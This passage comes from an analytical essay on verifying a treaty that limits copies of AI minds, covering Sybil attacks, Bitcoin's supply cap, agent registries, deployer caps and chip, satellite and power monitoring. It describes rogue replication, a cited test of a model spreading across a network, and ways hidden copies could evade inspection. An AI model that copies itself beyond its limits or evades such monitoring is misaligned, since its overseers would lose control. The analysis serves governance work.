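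Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder when the item being limited is kept far from other secrets. Digital minds may be the worst case, since a party's workers, plans and inventions could all be on the same chips. The party could move its most sensitive minds to a few closed sites and open the rest to inspection. But the closed sites would attract the same suspicion as Saddam's palaces, because they would be the best places to hide extra copies.

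A broader limit could reduce the need for intrusive inspection. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that inspectors would not have to tell a truck from a military vehicle. The cost to the civilian economy would have been enormous. A compute cap works similarly. The parties would give up some useful computing, but an inspector could check the total without reading anyone's thoughts.

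### Inspections that reveal less

The trade-off might also be less severe if inspectors learned only whether a party complied. The sensor designed for Votkinsk and the covers on New START warheads both worked roughly this way. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor with full access that would report only violations. Digital tools could take this further, with chips that report how much computing they have done, zero-knowledge proofs, or inspector minds that forget what they saw.

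Both sides still have to trust the monitor. The CIA used the UN teams in Iraq to spy, which shows that a rival can exploit a supposedly neutral inspector. A party might also design a device that approves illegal copies, just as the winner of the 2015 contest wrote warhead-checking software that approved items it should have rejected. Both sides would need to examine the device before using it, and the inspected party would need to make sure that it sent out only the agreed answer.

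Even a perfect monitoring device would reveal the locations of large data centres, because each party has to say where to install it. Others could then use those locations to plan an attack. A party could protect itself by storing copies of its minds elsewhere, so that its population would survive the destruction of its chips. But a hidden store would also let a violator regrow after the others had punished it, as soon as it found new chips.

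## Counting copies without a trusted register: Sybil attacks and Bitcoin

New START's inspectors knew they were dealing with two countries, but the parties to a copying limit may be harder to count. If each party may run a fixed number of copies, an agent that joins under 100 names gets 100 quotas. Families at Mawelle similarly made new nets to claim more turns, but making a half-mile net takes a lot of work. An AI agent can make a new name in a fraction of a second by generating a cryptographic key.

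Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. It may already be happening among AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, reports that security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 88 agents per person. Running many agents isn't dishonest in itself, but counting accounts would badly overestimate the number of independent parties.

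### Why messages can't prove that two parties are different

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examined whether strangers on a network could prevent this without a trusted body to check who is who. His model separates entities, such as computers under one owner's control, from the identities they present to others. Entities know one another only through messages. He otherwise made conditions easy for honest entities by assuming that every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. If honest entities can't tell who is who under these conditions, they will do no better on a real network.

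Encryption can show that two messages came from the same identity, but not that two identities belong to different entities. A tester can show this only by setting a task that one entity could not do alone. Douceur considers tests of communication, storage and computing power. In a computing test, the tester sends each identity a random number. The identity must find other numbers that, when combined with the first and put through a hash function, produce a result ending in a set number of zeros. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the only way to find them is trial and error. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes a single step.

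Suppose a treaty lets each party run 40 copies. Every applicant must prove that it has 1,000 chips, which is about what 40 copies need at two dozen chips each. Douceur's four results imply that an agent could pose as 100 parties, and collect 100 quotas, with this many chips:

| How the treaty admits members | Chips needed to pose as 100 parties |
|---|---|
| Members test all applicants at the same moment | 100,000 |
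| Members test applicants one after another | 1,000 |
| Any three members can vouch for a new one | 3,000 |
| Any three can vouch, and 300 honest members test at different times | 1,000 |

Testing every identity at once makes the attack expensive but doesn't prevent it, because an agent with 100 times the minimum hardware can do 100 tasks. If the tests happen one after another, the agent can reuse the same chips for each. Storage tests partly avoid this reuse, because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the stored data and expel any identity that fails to produce them. But the data would fill most of each party's disks.

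Vouching makes the attack easier. An agent with enough hardware to pass as three parties can have those three vouch for as many more as it likes. It can also get honest members to vouch for extra identities by showing a different name to each group of three while the other groups aren't testing.

The agent with 100,000 chips could start about 4,000 copies at once, all apparently legal. Agents with fewer chips couldn't use most of their quotas yet, but they could fill them as they bought hardware. If each party had a vote, they would also have 100 votes on any change to the rules.

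Douceur concludes that parties could tell one another apart without an authority only if they all had nearly equal resources, all tested every identity at the same time, and accepted an identity only when more parties vouched for it than there were faulty parties in the whole system. He considers these conditions unachievable in large networks. A dozen parties could probably agree on when to test, but they are unlikely to have equal hardware. But they could learn things that his model rules out, for example by visiting one another's data centres. A treaty among a few parties with large, known sites would be much less exposed to Sybil attacks than one that any agent could join online.

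Douceur also warns that systems without an obvious authority may still depend on one. A network that identifies computers by internet address relies on the organization that allocates the addresses, and one that uses keys built into hardware relies on whoever issued the keys. A treaty that counted registered chips would likewise depend on whoever kept the register.

Websites that want one account per person usually rely on someone else's identity check, such as the one required for a passport, phone contract or bank card. Reid and colleagues suggest something similar for agents, with at most one root credential for each human behind them. This would be harder for digital minds that answer to no human, because new copies of a mind share the same memories and passwords and have no bodies to fingerprint. The parties could instead look for groups of identities that behave alike, as online marketplaces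 do to find fake reviews, but honest parties running the same commercial model might also behave alike.

### How Bitcoin keeps its cap

Bitcoin, a digital currency that began in January 2009, lets anyone join under any number of names. Its pseudonymous inventor made extra names nearly useless. As Nakamoto explained in *Bitcoin* (2008), the network works like this:

1. People who make payments announce them to the network's computers, called nodes.
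2. Some nodes, now known as miners, collect the payments into a block and race to solve a hash puzzle much like Douceur's.
3. The winner sends its block to everyone. The first entry in the block pays the winner a reward in new coins.
4. Every node checks the block and rejects it if any entry breaks the rules, for example by spending the same coin twice.
5. Miners accept a block by building the next one on top of it. The chain that took the most work becomes the shared record.

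Nakamoto rejected giving each internet address a vote, because some people can obtain many addresses. With the puzzle, a miner that has 1% of the computing power wins about 1% of the blocks, whether it uses one name or a hundred. Douceur's result still holds, but a miner gains nothing by using many names.

The cap on coins is one of the rules that nodes check. Miners earned 50 new coins for each of the first 210,000 blocks, which took about four years at roughly ten minutes a block. The reward halves after every further 210,000 blocks, so the total approaches

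210,000 × (50 + 25 + 12.5 + …) = 210,000 × 100 = 21,000,000.

The Bitcoin Institute's *Bitcoin monetary design* gives the exact maximum supply as 20,999,999.9769 coins, because the software rounds each reward down to the nearest hundred-millionth of a coin. The reward reaches zero at the 33rd halving, around 2140. Adding more machines doesn't create coins faster in the long run, because the puzzles get harder. A miner that paid itself too much would waste its work, since the other nodes would reject its block.

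The original code had a flaw that could have broken the cap after 64 halvings, or about 250 years. From that point on, the programming language does not define the result of the operation that calculated the reward. Learn Bitcoin, an educational site, explains that the network would have started issuing coins again. The fix, bips.dev's *BIP 42*, came out on 1 April 2014 and jokingly presented a finite supply as a controversial new idea. schildbach (2014), in *Revert "Add BIP 42"*, asked to withdraw it in case someone took it seriously, and the developer Gregory Maxwell replied that the change was real. Bitcoin's developers had more than two centuries to fix the flaw, but parties that enforced a copying limit with shared software might have only days, because a flaw would affect all of them at once and copies can multiply quickly.

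Bitcoin also depends on honest miners having more computing power than any group of attackers. An attacker can try to undo a payment by secretly building a rival chain. An attacker with a share *a* of the computing power, where *a* is less than half, has a probability of (*a* / (1 − *a*))^*z* of ever making up a deficit of *z* blocks. With half or more, it is certain to catch up eventually. Nakamoto calculated how long someone should wait after receiving a payment to bring the risk of losing it below 0.1%. The wait is five blocks, or about 50 minutes, if the attacker has 10% of the power, and 340 blocks, or more than two days, if it has 45%.

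Even an attacker with a majority couldn't give itself extra coins or take coins that had never belonged to it, because honest nodes would reject any block that did either, however much work had gone into it. The cap would change only if the people who run nodes switched to software with a different rule.

### A ledger can count licences but not minds

AI agents could build a similar ledger for licences to run copies. It might issue a million licences, and no party could create an extra one or sell the same one twice. But an unlicensed copy can still work, plan and copy itself, because it is a program running on a chip. A bitcoin, by contrast, exists only as an entry in Bitcoin's ledger, so it is worthless if every node rejects it.

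A ledger also can't check what happens outside it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) discusses oracles, services that feed outside data to a ledger. An oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. It could likewise show that a figure came from a data centre's meter, but not that the meter was accurate or that the party had no other data centre. Some computers can certify that they ran a particular program, but the certificate doesn't show what other computers were running.

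Copying Bitcoin's software is another way around its cap. Anyone can use the code to start a rival currency with different rules. Dogecoin descends from Bitcoin's code and has no cap. Bitcoin's owners can mostly ignore this, because a new dogecoin isn't a bitcoin and nobody has to accept it. Parties to a copying limit couldn't ignore a rival ledger that issued another million licences, because the minds it licensed would compete with everyone else's for work and hardware. The original ledger would restrain outsiders only if most of the world refused to trade with minds it didn't list, so it would need trade restrictions like those in the seal and ozone treaties.

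### Quotas that follow hardware

The idea that does carry over from Bitcoin is to tie quotas to something scarce, so that extra names bring no advantage. For instance, a treaty could allow one copy for every 50 chips. An agent with 100,000 chips would then get 2,000 copies whether it joined under one name or a hundred.

At a fixed rate, however, the number of copies would grow with the number of chips. To cap the total, the treaty would have to divide a fixed number of copies among the parties in proportion to their chips, much as Bitcoin does with its new coins. Suppose ten parties have 100,000 chips each and share a limit of 20,000 copies, so each gets 2,000. If one party doubles its chips, its quota rises to 3,636 and each of the others falls to 1,818. The others then have a reason to buy more chips. Once they have all doubled, each is back at 2,000 copies, and together they own a million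 more chips than before.

Those extra chips would make the limit more dangerous to rely on. At two dozen chips per copy, the parties could run about 83,000 copies if the agreement collapsed, compared with 42,000 before. They could stop the race by fixing the quotas according to who owned what on a certain date, but that would permanently favour whoever was ahead then.

A treaty that tried to favour smaller owners would bring back the Sybil problem. Suppose a party's quota were the square root of its number of chips, so that 10,000 chips earned 100 copies. The party could pretend to be 100 parties with 100 chips each, which would get 10 copies each, or 1,000 in all. Parties gain by splitting up if a rule gives small owners more copies per chip, and by pooling their chips under one name if it gives small owners fewer. Only a proportional rule removes both incentives. So if the parties can't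 verify identities, they have little choice but to give most of the quotas to whoever owns most of the hardware.

Reid and colleagues describe how such an advantage could grow. In experiments, more capable agents got better deals when negotiating with other agents. The more capable agents might then spend their profits on more compute and become even more capable. That second step is a conjecture, but it seems plausible for digital minds that can earn money and buy chips. A party that gained more than half of the computing power could also rewrite the recent history of a ledger built like Bitcoin. Reid and colleagues suggest corrections such as taxes and ceilings. But a ceiling on each owner works only if a large owner can't pose as many small ones, so the parties would again need a way to verify identities.

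### Registering each copy under a responsible person

Governments already keep registers of people, companies, ships and land. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes that they also register AI agents, under a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Each agent's entry would link it to a legal person, meaning a human, a company or another body that the law can hold responsible.

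Before an agent copied itself, software attached to it would check rules that the legal person had set. These would state how many copies the agent may make, whether those copies may make more, where they may run and how long their permission lasts. Each permitted copy would get its own entry when it was created, listed under the agent that made it. If an agent may make ten copies, and each of those may make ten more that can't copy themselves, there can be at most 111 agents, including the original.

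The rules could make the legal person liable for any copy made without registration and require registered agents to report unregistered ones they come across. Banks, airlines and other businesses would refuse to deal with an agent without a valid entry. If the legal person withdrew an agent's authority, its copies would lose theirs too.

AULA would give a copying treaty a link between each copy and someone whom others can punish, which Bitcoin can't provide. But its main purpose is to settle who is liable when an agent causes harm. The law would set minimum requirements and owners would choose their own limits above them, so it would count copies without capping the world's total. AULA is also largely untested. Simulations were under way when the proposal appeared, but Blycha and colleagues reported no results.

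One owner can also set up 100 companies, each a separate legal person. A state can check who controls them. Australia, for example, gives company directors personal identification numbers. A copying treaty that relied on company registers would have to count the people or minds in control, or the same owner would get 100 quotas.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that AULA can't stop an openly available model from copying itself onto hardware outside the system. They cite a test by the AI company Anthropic in which such a model spread to all eight computers on a network in four out of five trials, although the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. An unregistered copy would have more trouble obtaining money, data and computing power, but how much more would depend on how many businesses took part. Allen and colleagues point out that cryptocurrencies let people open accounts and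 move money without identifying themselves, and warn that combining them with AI could produce agents that nobody can stop. If an unregistered copy could pay a seller who didn't check the register, being unregistered would hardly limit it.

### Limits that a deployer can set

An organization doesn't need a registry to limit its own agents. According to Reid and colleagues, a company that runs every agent in a system can cap how many run at once and how much computing power they use, give each one an expiry time, and make an agent's helpers shut down when that agent does. Spending limits work too. If each copy costs $100 a day and the company's account stops paying at $10,000 a day, the company can have at most 100 copies. These controls could prevent many accidents, such as a programming error that makes an agent keep starting new copies.

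Limits on copying work less well once agents leave the deployer's control. Organizations that share a platform can agree on common rules, but on the open internet nobody has authority over all the agents. Reid and colleagues describe a danger they call rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. The deployer's caps can limit this at first. But if the copies start paying their own bills or stealing computing power, they no longer depend on the deployer's account, and nobody can order all of them to stop.

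Like the Soviet whaling inspectors, caps of this kind work only if whoever controls them wants to comply. The other parties would need some way to check the settings themselves.

### Which parts need a state

Independent parties could do some of the work of registration themselves:

| Task | Could independent parties do it? |
|---|---|
| Keep a record of licences that nobody can secretly change | Yes, with a shared ledger |
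| Refuse to deal with unregistered minds | Yes, each party can decide this alone |
| Report unregistered minds | Yes, if they agree on who checks the reports |
| Stop anyone from registering under several names | Only with an issuer of identities that they all trust |
| Make an unwilling owner register | Only by cutting off trade or using force |
| Make an owner pay for illegal copies | Only if it has left a deposit or they can seize its property |

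A trusted issuer doesn't have to be a state. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, issues free certificates that let browsers connect securely to websites, and most of the web came to accept them without a government order. Reid and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for AI agents. But a Let's Encrypt certificate shows only that someone controls a web address, and one person can own thousands of addresses. An issuer for a copying limit would have to find out whether two applicants were the same party, which is much harder. States can do this for humans because they record births, inspect documents and punish fraud.

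The last two tasks in the table depend on force. A state can fine an owner who fails to register, seize the owner's machines and enforce a court's award of damages. Independent parties would have to do these things themselves or rely on deposits and embargoes.

States have only begun to build registers of this kind. The EU's AI Act requires companies to list certain high-risk AI systems in a database, but being listed doesn't control what a system does afterwards. Estonia is testing identity codes for AI agents, and a draft law in Vietnam would give software an electronic identity linked to its owner.

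Even if every country registered its digital minds, a worldwide limit would require each to trust the others' registers. A government that wanted more copies could leave them off its own register, as the Soviet Union left whales out of its catch reports. No authority above governments can inspect their registers, so each government would need evidence of copying that didn't come from the government it suspected.

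## Monitoring computer hardware to find hidden copies

Copies that a government leaves off its register still need hardware to run on. A stored mind is a file and is easy to hide, but a million running copies, at 24 chips each, would need 24 million chips, matching cooling equipment, and about 24 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of two dozen large nuclear reactors.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judged chips the easiest thing to account for when checking an AI agreement. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space.

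Most proposals for monitoring hardware are about training AI models, not copying them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described an early version. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, and their owner would keep enough records to show inspectors how training had produced it. Monitors would also track the chip supply so that nobody could build up a large stock unnoticed.

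A copying limit is harder to check than a limit on training because each copy needs few chips. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for activities that use thousands of chips, but a party with 5,000 chips could run about 200 copies. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that monitoring every copy of a deployed model is difficult, because inspectors would have to know about all the computing used to run the copies. Hardware monitoring therefore suits a limit that allows many thousands of copies and can tolerate a few hundred extra.

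Some tools for limiting training would do little to prevent copying. Scher and Thiergart suggest capping the data that can pass between groups of, say, 128 chips. This would make it very inefficient to train one large model across many groups, but each group could still run five copies. The cap might at least delay the arrival of new minds at a group. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) mentions a cap as low as 1 megabit a second. At that speed, a one-terabyte mind would take three months to reach a group, though the group could then copy it internally.

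### What the parties need to check

Baker and colleagues would have each party declare its large stocks of chips and what it uses them for. The others would then check four things:

1. The declared work really took place.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
4. The party has no large undeclared stock of chips.

A violator would try to evade the check most likely to miss it, so the weakest check largely determines the detection probability. If three of the checks would catch 90% of violations and the fourth only 20%, the parties should assume a 20% chance of detection. In the earlier model, that was enough to deter a violator that expected to earn 5 per period after breakout, but not one that expected to earn 100.

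The fourth check is probably the weakest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

The parties could combine six kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it reveals to rivals | Who must be trusted | Readiness |
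|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Where new chips go | How much hardware each party buys | Chipmakers, or inspectors at their factories | Feasible now for new chips |
| Declared sites | What a party admits to owning | Locations of data centres | The declaring party, until others check | Feasible now |
| Satellites and power records | Large, unusual buildings and steady electricity use | Little from satellites, more from records of the power grid | Nobody for satellites, electricity suppliers for records | Works mainly for large sites |
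| Inspection | Chips that are physically present | Whatever the inspectors see | The inspectors | Feasible now |
| Signed reports from chips | Which programs and minds ran | Very little, unless the security fails | The chips' designers and makers | Partly available, but not secure against major states |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work is genuine | Stored minds and code, if the shared data centre leaks | Those who build and guard that data centre | Needs years of work |

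### Following chips from the factory

A few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could record every chip at the factory, then check the locations of random samples until the owners scrap the chips. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production, since they would have few factories to close.

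Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly train one model across many sites. This reason applies even more strongly to copies, which may not need to work together.

Tracking would also stop a violator from adding hardware to expand its hidden population, as the violator in the earlier model did. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, a violator has only the chips it hid before the agreement began. Better software could still let it run more copies on those chips.

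Finding those older chips is the main difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. But investigators would also need to know where the chips are, and Epoch AI located only 15% of the total in a separate survey of the largest data centres.

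Chips could help by proving roughly where they are. A server sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within a millisecond of the challenge being sent must come from less than 150 kilometres away. Answers to several servers would narrow the area. A party might accept this more readily than an inspector's visit, because it needn't reveal the exact building. But it works only if the key stays secret, and Scher and Thiergart think this will probably require better security than chips have now.

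### Declared sites and inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans, has published one of the strictest proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have a coalition led by the United States and China find existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. It would ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

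If a copy needs two dozen chips, no unmonitored site could legally run one. After one more year of efficiency gains at the recent rate of 1.8 times a year, a copy would need only about 13 chips and an unmonitored site could run one, so the threshold would have to fall regularly.

Inspectors could start with existing technology. Scher and Thiergart describe them counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to show that none leave. This establishes how much hardware is there, but not what it is running. As with weapons inspections, inspectors may also see things their hosts want to keep secret. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI data centres well away from advanced weapons and the factories that make them, so that later inspections reveal less.

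Idle chips are a danger under a copying limit, but they are also the easiest to check, because an inspector can confirm that a machine has no power without learning anything about its owner's minds. Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors monitor running chips, and they admit that leaving chips in place would let a country that openly abandoned the agreement move fast. If the parties scrapped their chips and closed the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but they would lose everything else the chips can do.

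### What satellites and power records can show

Satellite images can show the equipment that cools chips, though not the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how this evidence changes with the size of a site. The numbers of copies in the table are based on an assumed two dozen chips per copy.

| Chips, in H100 equivalents | Copies | Power | Visible cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
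| 10,000 | About 420 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled units |
| 1,000 | About 40 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 4 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a building that small would stand out.

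One program for recognizing data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to establish a firm lower limit, and intelligence agencies may detect smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume in their estimates that nobody is trying to hide the site. They don't think monitors can rule out deliberately hidden facilities with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although one with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

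Electricity records have a similar limit. A supplier can see a 10-megawatt load, but factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can also use that much around the clock. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are this size. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres at the 0.1-megawatt scale, and millions of other businesses use a similar amount of power. If monitors checked a million customers and wrongly suspected 1% of them, they would have 10,000 false leads.

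Records for the whole grid could reveal an undeclared site if more electricity went into a region than its declared users consumed. But a government may not want rivals to know how its grid works, because they could attack it. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing one side's declarations with the other side's estimates inside a secure computer that reports only whether the two match. Even these reports might reveal the layout of the grid, or how much the other side's spies know about it, and Harack and colleagues have not solved this problem.

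### Reports from the chips themselves

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the chips could record what they run. Baker and colleagues describe how this might work. A chip would start up only with approved basic software, which would record which program ran, on what data and with what result. The chip would then sign the record with a key that the chip's owner can't read. Others could check the signature, and they could detect gaps if the software made the record impossible to erase.

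Harack and colleagues mention two versions that come closest to counting copies. In one, the chip records every model loaded into its memory and the time it was loaded. In the other, an inspector sends the chip a problem that it can answer quickly only if a particular model is already in memory. If the inspector challenges all of a party's chips at once, one chip can't answer for another, much as simultaneous tests stopped an agent from reusing its chips in Douceur's analysis of false identities. Nobody has yet designed a suitable problem. Even a perfect record of loaded models would show which minds were loaded but not how many tasks each was working on.

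Some of the technology already exists. Recent Nvidia chips have a security feature called "confidential computing", which can run an approved program on data without letting the people who use the result read the data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code, then ran it on private data from more than one organization without exposing the data. Harack thinks this is probably secure enough for commercial models, but wouldn't rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. A copying limit would probably include rival states, which would need something stronger.

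The record of chip security supports his caution. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security features made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems. Monitors could attach a device that records the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure each chip's power use. The parties could design simple devices together, build them in older factories and take samples apart to look for hidden functions. Harack and colleagues think these might be ready after several months of focused work. Sensors would be less precise than reports from inside the chip, and monitors might need millions of them.

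*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way for rivals who have no processor they both trust to record all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips. The record gives inspectors raw evidence of what the chips did, but they still have to check it against the rules. The proposal does not cover how to find undeclared chips.

### Re-running samples of declared work

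A party could give inspectors a detailed but invented account of what its chips did. To test the account, inspectors can choose random pieces of the declared work, run them again and compare the results. If 5% of the pieces are false, a random sample of 45 has a 90% chance of including at least one false piece. Computers don't always reproduce a result exactly, so the comparison has to allow for small differences.

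To do this without handing over its minds, the party would first publish a short code for each piece of work, computed with a hash function like the ones Bitcoin uses. Later it would bring the full data to a shared data centre, which would use the code to check that nobody had changed the data, run the test and release only the result. Both sides would have to build and guard the data centre together. Harack and colleagues aren't certain that anyone can make one secure enough. They estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that a wider system would take one to three years of intense effort.

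To re-run part of a mind's work, the shared data centre has to run another copy of that mind. A treaty limiting copying would therefore need a small exemption for copies that exist only for testing.

A genuine account may still be incomplete, so inspectors also have to compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and the sensors can account for its computing to within 5%. The unaccounted computing, equivalent to 5,000 chips, could run about 200 copies. In a data centre with 1,000 chips, the same error would be enough for only two.

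### Proving that a machine is empty

Sometimes the parties will want to know that a machine contains no mind at all. For example, a party that holds a rival's spare chips as a deposit would want to be sure that the machines were empty. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), proposed a method for small, cheap devices:

1. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its memory.
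2. The device stores the data, overwriting everything except a small built-in program that it can't change.
3. The device sends the data back, or a short code that it could only have computed from all of the data.

The device can't compress random data to make room for anything else, so if it answers correctly, nothing else was in its memory at that moment. As *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) explains, this lets an inspector rule out malicious software without examining what the device held before. That would suit a party that doesn't want anyone to read its minds. Some later versions also time the answers, to show that they come from the device rather than a more distant machine.

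Perito and Tsudik acknowledged that their method is resource-intensive, and an AI data centre has far more memory than the devices they had in mind. Filling a chip's 80 gigabytes of memory over a link of 10 gigabits a second would take about a minute, but filling a petabyte of disk storage would take about nine days. Inspectors would need many links, or would have to disconnect the disks and test only the chips.

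The proof covers only the machine that the inspector tests, and only if the inspector knows how much memory it has. It can't rule out other machines or a copy of the mind saved elsewhere before the test. The machine could also load a new mind as soon as the test ended. To check that it hadn't, the inspector could leave the random data in place and ask for pieces of it at unpredictable times. If the owner doesn't need the chip, cutting its power would be simpler.

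### How many copies could be hidden?

All this evidence can give an upper bound on the number of hidden copies. Let U be the number of undeclared chips, D the number of declared chips, e the share of declared computing that inspectors can't explain, and c the number of chips that a copy needs. Then

hidden copies ≤ (U + eD) / c.

Suppose the world has 20.2 million chips of equal power, and the parties declare all but a million. At 24 chips per copy, the 19.2 million declared chips could run at most 800,000 copies, even if they did nothing else. The undeclared million could run almost 42,000 more. If inspectors can't account for 5% of the declared computing, another 40,000 copies could be hidden there.

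The bound grows if more chips turn out to be undeclared, and as software improves. The last two rows of the table assume that efficiency keeps increasing by a factor of 1.8 each year.

| Undeclared chips | Declared computing unexplained | Chips per copy | Most copies in total | Most hidden copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | None | 24 | 842,000 | 42,000 |
| 1 million | 5% | 24 | 842,000 | 82,000 |
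| 3 million | 5% | 24 | 842,000 | 161,000 |
| 3 million, a year later | 5% | 13.3 | 1.5 million | 290,000 |
| 3 million, two years later | 5% | 7.4 | 2.7 million | 521,000 |

These figures are upper limits based on the evidence, not estimates of how many hidden copies are likely, because the undeclared chips might be broken, scattered among many owners or busy with other work.

The number of hidden copies depends even more on how a copy is defined than on how many chips are hidden. By Epoch AI's measure of text output, the hidden chips in the second row could run nearly 29 million workers instead of 82,000 copies.

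A limit on compute avoids this problem. In the second row, just under 10% of the world's computing is unaccounted for, however the parties define a copy. In the third row, the share is 19%, and better software doesn't change it as long as everyone can use that software. Parties who mainly fear losing a conflict might care most about this share. Those worried about wages would care about the number of copies, which grows as software improves.

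If a single party held all one million undeclared chips, it would have about 5% as many as everyone else declared. In one version of the earlier model, that was enough to deter the others from punishing it. The share would fall below 2% in a year if the world's stock of chips tripled, as world compute roughly did in 2025, and all the new chips went to monitored sites. Scher and colleagues warn against relying on this decline, because they think the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

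More efficient software also makes hidden sites harder to find. If efficiency improves 1.8 times a year, the roughly 420 copies that now need a 10,000-chip data centre would fit in one with 1,000 chips after about four years, and the smaller site would be much harder to recognize in satellite images. The computing needed for training may fall faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year, which would produce the same tenfold reduction in about two years.

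The parties could respond by tightening the cap. They would have to cut the permitted computing by 44% annually to hold the number of copies steady against efficiency gains of 1.8 times a year. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research that makes AI more efficient. They hope to enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Enforcement would be much harder with digital minds, because a party could copy one skilled researcher thousands of times. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also points out that checks on monitored chips can't rule out progress in small secret data centres.

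Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold AI below a fixed level of computing or ability forever. They see monitoring as a way to gain time to prepare defences. A copying limit might face the same problem, although its parties could lower the cap each year.

### Monitoring without states

Independent AI agents could use some of this evidence without a government's help. Any party with access to satellite images can look for large data centres. Parties can also agree to admit inspectors, install sensors and re-run one another's work. They can't force anyone to cooperate, but they could treat a refusal as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

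Tracking chips requires chipmakers to cooperate. A state can order a company to keep records and can punish smugglers. Independent parties could instead refuse to buy from any chipmaker that sells untracked chips, which would work if they made up most of its customers. They could put similar pressure on an electricity supplier that refused to share its records, but not on a party that generated its own power.

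The absence of states would weaken the search for undeclared chips more than any other check, and this search is probably already the weakest one. Scher and colleagues would give the job to intelligence agencies and police, who can intercept messages, question suspects and search buildings. Without them, the parties would lose much of their ability to carry out the search. They might accept a larger margin of error, or offer rewards for information about hidden chips.

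There may also be fewer informers. Baker and colleagues consider six methods strong enough to build on, and three of them (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) depend on people. They count 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini, any of whom might reveal a violation. As AI takes over this work, fewer humans will know what a data centre is doing. A clan of loyal copies might have no human staff. AI inspectors could do some of the checking, but unlike employees, they would need to be given access to the site.

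If a suspected violator makes its own chips, its rivals can't trust the chips' signed reports, because the violator would also have designed the system that produces them. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors could take random samples apart, but they would need to rely more on external sensors and on devices that both sides built together.

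Agents enforcing a copying limit would also need to know how many chips a party had made. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a factory for the most advanced chips in secret, because such factories are too large and complex. As software improves, simpler chips from smaller factories may be enough to run a mind. Even then, they expect the factories to be easier to find than the data centres that use the chips. Tracking the machines that make chips would help too, as long as parties still had to buy those machines from someone else.

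Digital minds might eventually make those machines themselves. The ceiling of 842,000 copies in the example depends on a reliable count of existing chips. If a party could make everything it needed on its own territory, the others would have to watch its factories continuously or give up that ceiling.

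## Inspector minds, jointly built enforcers and the fate of illegal copies

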